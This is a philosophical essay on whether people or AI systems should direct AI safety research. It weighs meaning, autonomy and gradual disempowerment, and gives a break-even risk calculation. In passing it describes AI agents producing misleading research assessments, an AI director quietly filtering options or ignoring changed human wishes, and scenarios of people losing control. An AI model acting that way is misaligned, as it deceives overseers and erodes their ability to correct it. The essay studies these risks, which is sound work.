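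Weak and strong automation differ in whether research needs people, not in whether people direct it. An AI system could choose every question in a laboratory and rely on people only for experiments it couldn't run itself, and that would be weak automation. The people might still find their work meaningful, as many junior scientists do when working on a professor's questions. Togelius says people should absolutely avoid making creative work redundant if there are no equally meaningful roles to move into. If there were such roles, his complaint on behalf of researchers would be much weaker.

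He also claims in the same post that it is crucial for humans to be in charge of their own progress. This concern would remain even if every researcher found a better job.

### Chess, achievement and fire

Another panellist pointed out that people still play chess although computers play it far better, and suggested that people could likewise keep doing science as a hobby. Togelius loves games but doesn't think playing them is as meaningful as advancing knowledge.

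The philosopher Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) helps show what they disagree about. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some product. Much of its value comes from the effort and reasoning it requires, so the product needn't be useful. Beating a strong opponent at chess can be an achievement, and so can working out a proof that a computer found yesterday. If difficulty and skill were all that mattered, hobby scientists would lose little, but Togelius wants his work to add something new to the world.

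Directing research can be an achievement in Bradford's sense, because choosing a fruitful question is difficult and takes skill. Laboratory P's human director would therefore have achieved something that nobody at Laboratory A had, even though the AI director at A produced the same results. This achievement seems to have final value, but it benefits only one person, or at most a small staff.

Pride in doing the work oneself also fits awkwardly with safety research, which is more like firefighting than chess. A firefighter may rightly be proud of carrying someone out of a burning house, because it is difficult and somebody needed it. But if he kept a faster crew waiting outside so that he could make the rescue himself, he would have misunderstood the job. If the other crew were no faster, he would do nothing wrong by going in, but his pride would still be a minor consideration.

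Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, says in his December 2008 blog essay *Amputation of Destiny* that people in need of rescue should be rescued as fast as possible, after which the job is done. He says preventing suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because the rescuers may run out of people to rescue. A safety researcher who hoped that the dangers would last as long as her career would be like a firefighter who hoped for more fires.

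Togelius's answer about cancer also applies poorly to safety research. A slower cure for cancer would still arrive, but a slower solution to a safety problem might come after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent, and a bad enough catastrophe would also end human science. People who cherish research therefore have their own reason to want safety research directed by whoever would do it most safely, human or AI.

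The comparison with firefighting fails in one respect, because firefighters don't decide how the owners will live in the house afterwards, while some safety research may influence how people live in the future. The claim about humanity depends on safety research having that influence.

### The result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

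Perhaps people also want to make a difference in the world. Nozick therefore imagined a "result machine", which would produce whatever results a person would have produced and make her contribution to shared activities. He still found something missing. He was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them, and he suggested that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

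Laboratory A is close to what Nozick called a result machine for the people who would otherwise have directed the research. It makes the same discoveries and drops the same projects as they would have. If Nozick is right, these people have lost something even though the world is no worse.

Nozick's thought experiment, however, is about a whole life. A dishwasher also produces a result that people would otherwise have to produce themselves, yet few owners feel that it is living their lives for them. The thought experiment therefore supports human direction of safety research only if directing that research is part of living one's own life. That may be true for a few researchers, but anyone extending the argument to other people would have to show why safety research differs from washing dishes.

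In 1989, Nozick added that his question about the experience machine was whether plugging in would be the best life, not whether it would be better than "extremely dire alternatives" such as torture. The same restriction seems sensible for the result machine. The thought experiment may give people a reason to prefer P to an equally safe A, but it doesn't give them a reason to refuse an AI director that would prevent a disaster.

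### Help that leaves nothing to decide

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Free to Optimize*, worries about help so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. He imagines an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. By one way of counting, she made 99.975% of the money herself. But if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million.

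He compares this with an AI that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do. If both AIs predict her correctly, she ends up with:

| | AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She works hard | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| She does nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Difference her work makes | $0 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is far larger, but it leaves her more in control because every dollar she earns is an extra dollar. Yudkowsky agrees, though he presents an objection. Once the first AI has given her the $250 and left, she really will have only $250 if she stops working.

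The example shows why choosing the projects isn't enough to steer research. Suppose people in a laboratory choose every project, but an AI system quietly repairs each mistake, so the world ends up just as safe whatever they choose, even if they choose at random. In Laboratory P, by contrast, the results would have been worse if people had chosen badly.

It is odd, though, to want outcomes to depend on our choices in safety research. People install smoke alarms and seat belts so that less will depend on their choices in an emergency. A patient may want to choose her own career but would be glad if her recovery from surgery didn't depend on any of her decisions.

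Yudkowsky seems to agree. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it, which is the opposite of Togelius's answer. But he thinks steering matters when people make a life for themselves, and he suggests that a powerful AI could help by improving the rules of the world and then not meddling. The rules would have to be stable and clear enough for people to plan around them, as they plan around gravity.

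An AI that directed safety research might provide this kind of help by removing dangers that would otherwise cut people's plans short, leaving them freer to run their lives. Someone who cares deeply about self-direction could therefore welcome such an AI if she trusted whoever chose the rules.

### What safety research settles

Yudkowsky's other essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, is about choosing the rules. It discusses the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels whose people live for about four hundred years in comfort while superintelligent machines called Minds run everything important. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over as main characters. The question compares two civilisations with equal results, and he expects many readers to prefer the one without Minds.

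Yudkowsky imagines readers protesting that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without its Minds. He answers that they are then calling the Minds a necessary evil. A reader commenting on the essay thinks the Minds are worth accepting even so, because human societies need something like them for protection from people who seize power. That may be true, but it doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's comparison, since the Minds could be worth having and still have a drawback.

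He would like existing people to grow wiser and then decide what sort of galaxy to create, instead of having a superintelligence decide for them. He also dislikes giving people small jobs that a Mind could do better almost instantly, just to give them meaning. A laboratory that let its staff direct a few token projects for morale would be doing something similar.

The two essays are consistent if curing a disease is different from deciding what kind of future to have. Safety research seems to involve both, and a defender of human direction can argue from that:

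1. Safety research helps to fix what AI systems will value and what limits they will have.
2. Those systems will shape later choices, including which options people have and what they come to want.
3. So whoever directs the research partly decides what people will become.
4. It is good in itself for people to decide what they become.
5. So people lose something of value if an AI system directs the research, even if the results are the same.

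Suppose researchers at the chatbot company study emotional dependence and define a healthy user as one who spends more time with other people each month. The company then trains its chatbots to increase that time. Twenty years later, millions of adults have talked to these chatbots since childhood and have learned part of their idea of friendship from them. A hermit might reasonably complain that the researchers had decided how much solitude is worth without asking anyone. In *Making AI Political*, another post from December 2025, Togelius grants that alignment research has produced ingenious methods, but he says it leaves open what or whom the models should be aligned to. He doubts that people will ever agree on ethics, so he wants to settle these questions through politics.

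The first premise covers only part of safety research. For example, a study of whether a monitor catches attacks on a company's network does little to settle anyone's values. And research on how to correct or switch off AI systems keeps later choices open, so an AI that directed this research well would give people more control over their future.

The second premise is plausible, but it also applies to many other things. Television changed what people wanted and how families spent their evenings, and the public didn't direct the research behind it. Nobody designed television to change family life, though, whereas a company can deliberately train an AI system to have particular values. Still, if humanity has managed without steering television, its interest in steering safety research may be a matter of degree.

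The inference is also weaker than it looks, because people can make rules their own after someone else has written them. American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946. The Japanese parliament revised and adopted it, and the country has not amended it since, although some politicians still object to its foreign origin. If an AI director set sensible limits on future systems, and people chose to keep those limits when they could change them, it isn't obvious how much people would have lost.

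Later approval counts for less if the AI systems helped to produce it. People who grew up with the chatbots might approve of the idea of friendship they learned from them because they never learned another. Human directors could shape later opinion in the same way, as parents and teachers always have. Such influence is a reason to care most about early decisions that affect how people will judge later ones.

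### What people pay to decide

The fourth premise, that it is good in itself for people to decide what they become, may be the hardest to support. Economists have tested a related idea by measuring how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision or an outcome.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had pairs of participants take quizzes. In the main versions of the experiment, each participant looked at every question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely she was to answer her own questions correctly and how likely her partner was to answer his. She then made ten choices, each between a bet that paid $20 if she got a certain question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a different question right.

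To maximise their expected earnings, based on their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence can't easily explain the difference, because their estimates would already reflect it. On average, participants were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

The average premium was small, between $0.62 and $1.19 in an earlier version of the paper (Owens and colleagues, 2012). On a $20 bet, that is worth about three to six percentage points of probability, so a typical participant might have bet on herself when she thought she had a 50% chance and her partner had a 54% chance. The most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some paid to avoid control.

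These participants were paying to have their earnings depend on their own performance. This is closer to carrying out research than to directing it, because they chose the bet in either case. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) came closer to measuring the value of direction. Its participants were asked on what terms they would let another person make a decision that affected their earnings. At the worst terms a participant would accept, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been worth the same to her.

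Later, the experimenters turned each option into a plain lottery, with the same chances and prizes but no decision attached, and asked how much money each was worth to her. If, to use invented numbers, she valued the lottery from keeping the decision at $10 and the lottery from giving it up at $11, she must have been willing to forgo $1 just to decide. Most participants valued the decision itself in this way.

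*On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, found that people who valued deciding also tended to prefer self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, to dislike interference by others. Aversion to paternalism, the dislike of having others decide for one's own good, didn't seem to matter much. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* discusses earlier research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the prediction. If so little influence satisfies people, they may want to feel involved more than they want to steer.

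None of this shows that control has final value. When economists say that people value a decision intrinsically, they mean that people will pay more for it than it earns them. People also pay for cigarettes, but their willingness to pay doesn't make smoking good. Nozick thought that contact with reality was important whether or not people desired it, and that they desired it because it was important. Experiments can measure how much people desire control, but not whether control is worth desiring. And if paying a premium for control proved that it had final value, the many people who paid no premium would prove that it didn't.

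The experiments are an even poorer guide to what people are justified in doing when others are at risk. A participant who bet on herself gave up only about a dollar of her own money. If a correct answer would have freed a hostage, she would probably have bet on whoever was more likely to know it, and most people would think badly of her if she hadn't. It would be a serious mistake to infer from a 15% premium on a quiz that laboratories would be justified in accepting 15% less safety to keep control.

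### Whether humanity can steer

The experiments also involved individuals deciding for themselves, but hardly any of the eight billion people alive do safety research, and most have probably never heard of it. A result machine would not replace any work of theirs, because they contribute nothing to the research now. If human direction of the research is worth something to them, it must be because they belong to a group that is directing it.

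A group can steer its own future without every member taking part. For example, a choir chooses its own songs if the singers appoint a committee to choose them and can overrule it. If the owner of the rehearsal hall chooses, the choir hasn't chosen, even if it would have picked the same songs. The choir also hasn't chosen if one tenor imposes his choice on the others, even though he is a member.

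An AI company's research staff are part of humanity, but humanity didn't appoint them and can't overrule them. If humanity isn't directing safety research today, putting an AI in charge of it can't take that control away from humanity, though it might make control harder to gain later.

A defender could argue that humanity can steer its future without anyone being in charge. English speakers have together made their language what it is, though nobody directs it and most speakers leave no visible mark on it. Human researchers similarly take part in a wider conversation. They argue with friends, read the news and worry about their children, and some of this affects what they choose to study. The choices of an AI company's staff may therefore partly reflect what people in general care about, even though nobody appointed them to represent the public.

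This gives humanity some self-direction at most. The staff of a few companies are a narrow sample of the people in the conversation, and commercial pressure affects how they can act on it. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so an AI directing the research might respond to what people care about as well as the staff do, or better. A defender of human direction would have to explain why a choice that people influence through an AI's training is less their own than one they influence by socializing with a researcher. The defender might say that people can argue with a researcher and change her mind, but they can also argue with an AI system if it is designed to listen.

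Humanity could steer its future more fully if people had an organised way to set and revise the aims of safety research. The strongest form of the claim that it's valuable for humanity to steer its own future is therefore about a power people mostly don't have yet.

### When the risk falls on others

Even if a group could steer its future, one might object that autonomy usually covers only a person's own affairs. A patient may refuse an operation that would save her life, but a driver shouldn't disable a reliable automatic brake just because she enjoys braking for herself. Pedestrians would share the risk, just as everyone could be endangered by unsafe AI.

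The objection succeeds against an individual researcher or a single company, because neither can treat other people's safety as a private matter, however much they value their independence.

Humanity is in a different position, because a danger to everyone is its own affair. Peoples have often claimed the right to run their own affairs at some risk. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence from Britain in 1957, campaigned under a motto about preferring self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. Even if British officials had governed just as well, many Ghanaians would presumably still have wanted to govern themselves. Part of their complaint was that the British treated them as inferiors, which an AI directing research might not do. But self-government may also have mattered to them for its own sake, and if it did, humanity could have a similar interest in directing research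 that shapes its future.

This reply works well if people would direct the research as safely as an AI system would. Human direction then puts nobody in extra danger, so the objection doesn't apply. Similarly, a driver who brakes as reliably as an automatic system adds no risk by braking herself.

The reply is much weaker when human direction is more dangerous because, unlike a patient deciding about their own body, people who chose human direction would also be risking other people's lives. Suppose eight climbers are crossing a glacier and five of them want to find the way themselves, although a guide would make the crossing safer. The five may accept the danger for themselves, but the other three would be risking their lives for someone else's pleasure in navigating. Self-governing countries impose some risks on citizens who voted against them, and most people accept this within limits.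 It is harder to accept on behalf of children, or people who aren't born yet, when the risk could kill everybody.

Future people also have an interest in steering their own future. A catastrophe would take that away from them, so someone who values humanity's control over its future has to count the later decisions that people would never get to make. For that reason alone, she might let an AI system direct the research for a while if that made a long future much more likely and people could take back control of it afterwards.

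## How many small handovers could end human influence over research

People who let an AI system direct safety research temporarily would be counting on their ability to take the job back. They could lose that ability without deciding to give it up, through a series of small handovers, if each one made the next easier and made it harder to go back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen to society as a whole. In the most familiar stories of AI catastrophe, a system seizes power. In theirs, people and institutions replace human work with AI one task at a time, usually for good reasons, until people have little influence left over the institutions that shape their lives. The argument goes roughly as follows:

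1. The economy, culture and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people's deliberate efforts to influence them become less effective.
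4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI will help them do it more efficiently.
5. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over all of them.

The second premise is easy to overlook, because no society has ever managed without human labour. A government that wants to ignore its voters still needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did all these jobs, the government would have much less to fear from the public, even if the constitution stayed the same.

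### Extending the argument to research

Kulveit and colleagues say only that people could make analogous arguments about research. An extension of their argument to AI safety research, which they don't themselves spell out, might be:

1. People influence safety research deliberately, by funding, managing and regulating it, and also because laboratories can't do it without researchers.
2. AI systems come to propose better research questions than people do.
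3. Laboratories that follow these proposals move faster, so other laboratories copy them or fall behind.
4. Fewer people then train to judge research questions, because they expect AI to do it.
5. With few such people left, taking back the direction of research becomes slow and expensive.
6. So people keep the formal right to direct safety research but mostly lose the ability.

The first premise is plausible for researchers. Suppose the staff of the chatbot company think it is wrong to ignore emotional dependence. The company can't do its safety studies without them, so it has to listen when they complain or threaten to leave. If AI agents could carry out any study the managers asked for, the staff would lose this influence even if people still chose every question. Handing over the work of running studies can therefore weaken some people's say in the direction of research.

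The public has much less influence to lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that institutions are already responsive enough for people to correct them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions this. The assumption is more doubtful for safety research, because outsiders hardly influence what companies study now.

The second premise isn't true yet, judging by the tests of research taste. But laboratories might follow an AI system's proposals before those proposals are better than human ones, simply because they lead to publishable results sooner.

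The third step, competition, applies to safety research even though nobody buys safety studies, because companies do them before they release a model. Suppose a company where people pick the studies needs twelve months of work before each release, and a rival whose AI system picks them needs eight. In four years the first company can release four models and the rival six. The first company's managers would find it hard to defend their slower method unless they could show that it made the models safer. Universities and government institutes don't sell models, so they could keep people in charge of picking studies for longer.

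The fourth step can begin before AI is any good at choosing questions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may stop investing in human abilities because they expect AI to overtake them. A student who expects AI to choose the questions by the time she graduates has little reason to spend five years learning to choose them herself. If enough students agree with her, few people will have the skill, even if the forecast about AI was wrong. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a related problem. It predicts that scientists will become overseers of AI, but they develop the judgment for that through first-hand work on hard problems, so it isn't clear where later overseers will come from.

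Good judges of research would become more valuable as they became rarer, so laboratories might pay to train them. This would be only a partial remedy, because trained people can take jobs elsewhere, which gives each laboratory a reason to let others pay for the training.

The fifth step could happen without anyone forbidding human-directed research. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that once AI infrastructure dominates science, questions outside its agenda become harder to ask because work on them is slower, less visible and harder to fund. Its example is Genesis, an American government programme for AI-driven science whose priorities leave out climate research. The example shows how a choice built into expensive equipment could outlast the people who made it, but it doesn't show AI taking over the choice of questions, because people set those priorities.

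### Losing the power to change course

Much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear is a bad result. Institutions would stop meeting people's needs, and at worst people might be unable to keep themselves alive. The equal-results comparison excludes these outcomes. Laboratories P and A have the same findings and prospects, so A's research can't be drifting away from what people need.

Kulveit and colleagues also count it as a loss if people can no longer direct resources towards ends they have chosen, even if their standard of living stays high. Whether A involves this loss depends on what its AI director would do if people changed their minds. Suppose the public came to care far more about emotional dependence. If the director would change its agenda in response, people could still direct the research towards their own ends without picking any studies. If it wouldn't, A would probably serve them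 worse than P at some point, so the two laboratories wouldn't have equal prospects.

In the odd case that remains, A's director would ignore a change in people's wishes, but those wishes never change. The philosopher John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he is delighted to see. He doesn't want to leave, so the lock makes no difference to what he does, but he isn't free to go. Anyone who thinks the lock is bad for him can say that people have lost something in this version of A, even though the results are always the same.

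Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend a similar view about science in general. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but still want people to decide which questions matter. One of their reasons is that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. They think this reason would be just as strong if people had solved alignment and could verify it. They say that even if an AI system could predict an election perfectly, announcing the predicted winner wouldn't replace the vote.

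Someone could object that elections settle who has power in a society, and that few research questions need a vote. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices. They want people to set the standards for judging AI's proposals, to adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and to keep real authority to reject them. An AI system could draft the whole research agenda under those rules, but people would have to keep the power to change it. The part of the argument that still applies when human and AI direction produce equal results is therefore mainly an objection to handovers that people can't undo.

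### Aligned AI and the British crown

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He thinks its most convincing versions depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI systems do all the work, the income still goes to whoever owns the companies, and aligned systems could invest it for them. He can imagine everyone losing power even after people solve technical alignment, but he guesses this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

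He also objects to treating every handover as a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do better on all three counts. It could also increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. He says that refusing to hand over decisions to such a system could be a grave mistake. Bentham's Bulldog later made a similar case for handoff. The argument is a strong reply to anyone who simply counts the decisions that people no longer make.

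Davidson also expects companies to put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems are well enough aligned, they will make later systems better aligned, and those will improve the research further. If they are badly misaligned, the problem is the familiar one of AI working against people. The most distinctive form of gradual disempowerment requires systems to stay between these two conditions for years, and he thinks that middle state may be unstable. He allows that it could happen, and one way would be for the research to go wrong without anyone noticing. Agents that produced the convincing but misleading assessments described by Bowkis and colleagues would be poorly suited to correcting that research.

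Jan Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. A government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution, and officials could then end up approving decisions that none of them controlled. Or the systems might serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into something like a personal dictatorship. In a laboratory, an AI research director trained to follow the company's written priorities might keep following them after most of the staff, and even the managers, thought they were mistaken.

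Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. A company's managers could presumably do that today. It would be harder if the written priorities had also been used in contracts, safety policies and the training of later models, and if nobody could tell how these fitted together without asking the system.

Kulveit also warned that formal power can outlast real power. The British government does many things in the king's name, including collecting taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money, but now they have little say in taxes or spending.

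One reader answered that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it, not through any subtle process. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. In this reader's view, later British kings gave up their remaining power because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. The better analogy would then be AI systems taking over some countries by force and the rest surrendering, but gradual disempowerment was supposed to be a different kind of catastrophe. The same reader thought that persuasion also played some part, since aristocrats read writers who argued for giving more power to the people.

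The rejoinder weakens the crown as an example of power being lost unnoticed. But it doesn't show that formal power guarantees real power, because the king kept his title after losing his real power. The two can also separate without violence, as in organisations. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. An AI system that proposes the options and describes their advantages can gain real authority while managers still approve every decision.

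Another of the paper's authors objected that Davidson had looked at the economy, culture and the state separately, when the worry was that losses in one would cause losses in the others. For example, the idea that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible might spread and weaken resistance everywhere. Davidson replied that the links could work the other way, since all three start out serving people fairly well and might help keep one another that way. The exchange didn't settle which effect is stronger. In research, a strong public regulator could make companies keep training human experts, or companies that employed all the experts could leave the regulator with nobody to hire.

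### From reasonable steps to a bad end

In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) says he has long argued for handing more decisions to AI, because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgment in some fields. But he can also imagine a series of these handovers leading to an outcome he wouldn't want.

If every handover makes things better, judged by the same standard each time and counting all effects on everyone, then things must be better after the last handover than before the first. Anyone who expects a series of handovers to end badly therefore has to explain how steps that look reasonable could fail to be improvements in this full sense.

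One explanation is that the people who decide don't bear all the costs. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each can train people to judge research questions at a cost of 3. Trained people publish criticism and change jobs, so their work is worth 2 to each laboratory, whichever one trained them. This laboratory's net gain is:

| | The other laboratory trains people | The other laboratory doesn't |
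|---|---|---|
| This laboratory trains people | 1 | −1 |
| This laboratory doesn't | 2 | 0 |

Each laboratory gains by not training anyone, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises whenever training costs more than it is worth to the laboratory that pays, but less than it is worth to all of them together. If training were worth 4 to the laboratory that paid for it, both would train people.

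*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a similar problem, in which AI users decide how much of its output to check. Without communication or shared rules, relying on AI makes sense for each user but lowers the standards they all depend on, and this reliance can become hard to reverse. Hila finds that institutional norms can prevent this. The model is theoretical and isn't about laboratories. Still, a funder could require every laboratory it supports to train some people. Davidson also points out that the leading AI companies are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

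Handovers that are each reasonable can also be harmful in combination. A laboratory might have ten research areas, each with its own manager, where staff from any three areas could take over the rest in an emergency. The first seven handovers would leave enough people to do that, but the eighth wouldn't. If all ten managers hand over their areas in the same month, each may correctly observe when deciding that people still run the other nine. A weekly meeting would probably prevent this.

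The evidence for a single handover may also leave out some of its harm. A trial can show that an AI system picks better projects than people do without showing how relying on the system affects those people. In the mathematical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), as an adviser's influence over a person grows, she can secure less without relying on the adviser's messages, although her goals stay the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, a research team might at first choose well 60% of the time by itself and 80% of the time with an AI adviser. After five years, it might choose well 85% of the time with the adviser but only 40% of the time without it. Every annual review would show an improvement, but if the adviser failed, the team would choose worse than it did at the start.

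People's standards can also change as the handovers proceed. Researchers who work under an AI director for years may come to admire the kinds of questions it chooses. Each year's staff might then sincerely approve the next handover, even if the first year's staff would have been appalled by the final one. The later standards may be better, but the staff's approval alone wouldn't show that.

Even where all these pressures exist, the bad outcome isn't certain. Hila draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people follow one another into a new behaviour. Suppose one of ten laboratories will hand over its research agenda regardless, another will follow once one has done so, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will hand over, but if the second laboratory instead waits for three others to go first, only the first ever does. A single cautious laboratory can therefore make a large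 difference, though nobody may know in advance which one it is.

### When people can't go back

People can rely on AI and still be able to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment of people who survive requires both a loss of meaningful influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to restore it. A laboratory that could rebuild its human expertise in five years hasn't permanently lost control of its research.

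Five years may be too long, though. If people discovered that an AI director had neglected a serious danger, they might need to redirect the research within months. A handover of safety research can therefore be irreversible in practice even if people could eventually undo it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people could lose influence over institutions through a chain of steps, each leading to the next. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the abilities they no longer use, can't contest the AI's decisions, and can't reverse the delegation. People can interrupt this chain, for example by retraining or by keeping a few specialists in practice from the start.

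RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control. The AI systems would have to give power back and might not, people might no longer have the skills, and removing systems embedded in many decisions would be expensive and complicated. The first hardly applies to a laboratory that can still switch off its AI director, but the other two could apply well before any system resisted.

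Davidson thinks that because the process is gradual, people will have time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, whereas a sudden seizure of power might leave them no time. Boudreaux worries that there may be no dramatic moment to prompt people to act. Both can be right, because a slow process gives people more time only if somebody is measuring it.

### Measuring the loss

Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon have proposed a way to do so in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), which uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

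Take a committee of five people that chooses research projects by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems replace two of the people, there are still ten:

| Members of the coalition | Number of coalitions |
|---|---|
| Three people | 1 |
| Two people and one AI system | 6 |
| One person and two AI systems | 3 |

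People still hold three of the committee's five seats, but only one of the ten possible three-member majorities is entirely human. If the two AI systems are copies that always agree, they need to persuade only one person to win any vote.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose influence. AI can remove people from a decision, join the group that decides, or control which options people see. The last is the hardest to detect. An AI system might reduce fifty possible projects to a shortlist of three and leave the choice to an all-human committee. Someone counting the committee's votes would see no loss of human influence, even if the system had left out every study of emotional dependence.

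In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That can't fully define human disempowerment, because a laboratory with one all-powerful human director would also fit. The model gives people something to measure, but it doesn't show whether society is moving towards that end, or how fast.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. If the override rate fell from 20% to 2%, the system might have improved, or people might have stopped reading its proposals. A laboratory could find out which by mixing in a few deliberately bad proposals and seeing whether anyone rejected them.

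Figures on AI use have the same weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that these figures don't separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. A researcher whose agents write all her code may be freer to pursue her own questions, but Anthropic's automation index doesn't distinguish her from a colleague who does whatever the agents suggest.

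The largest direct measurement so far concerns ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of the others, users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and seem to have sent them unchanged.

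Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users rated these conversations higher than average. If researchers react the same way, a laboratory couldn't rely on staff satisfaction to tell whether an AI system was making too many of their decisions.

Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves, provided people can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. By that standard, a researcher loses nothing important by letting AI choose a statistical test, but she does if she can no longer tell which dangers she cares about. Their study covers single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about whole institutions over many years. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of who really chooses the questions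 in safety research, although *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for measures of human influence in research.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A laboratory could do this by having its staff choose projects for three months each year without seeing the AI system's proposals. If the staff took twice as long to choose as the year before, managers would know that returning to human decision-making was becoming harder while they could still act. The test would slow down safety research, and it would do so more as the AI director improved.

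## How much safety human direction could be worth

Tests that keep people in practice at choosing projects slow down safety research, so they probably reduce safety somewhat. Anyone who thinks human direction has final value has to decide how much safety it is worth. If it isn't worth any, that value matters only when choosing between equally safe laboratories.

### The break-even point

Let *V* be the value of a future in which AI causes no catastrophe, and let *S* be the extra value of that future if people directed the safety research behind it. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if people direct the research, and *r* the probability if an AI system does. Suppose that a catastrophe is worth nothing and that people enjoy *S* only if they avoid one. The expected values are

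human direction: (1 − *p*) × (*V* + *S*)

AI direction: (1 − *r*) × *V*

Human direction is better if its expected value is higher. Multiplying out and removing *V* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*) × *S* > (*p* − *r*) × *V*, which means

*S* ÷ *V* > (*p* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

If the risk is 10% with people in charge and 8% with an AI system, human direction has to add more than 0.02 ÷ 0.90, or about 2.2%, to the value of a safe future. If the risks are 20% and 5%, it has to add more than 0.15 ÷ 0.80, or 18.75%.

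Even 2.2% is a lot, because *V* includes everything good that anyone will ever enjoy in a safe future. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, two percentage points of risk amount to 160 million expected deaths. The satisfaction of a few thousand researchers matters far less than that. Humanity's control over its own future might matter as much, but only if people would lose it by letting an AI system direct safety research. If they could take back direction of the research after ten years, they would lose ten years' worth of *S* and keep the rest.

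Assigning a catastrophe zero value also favours human direction. If a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe future would be good, both thresholds double, to 4.4% and 37.5%.

All these inputs are invented, and published estimates of AI risk can't replace them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. But his estimate covers the overall risk, while the threshold depends mostly on the gap between *p* and *r*. With a gap of two percentage points, the threshold is 2.2% if the human risk is 10% and 2.5% if it is 20%. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the gap.

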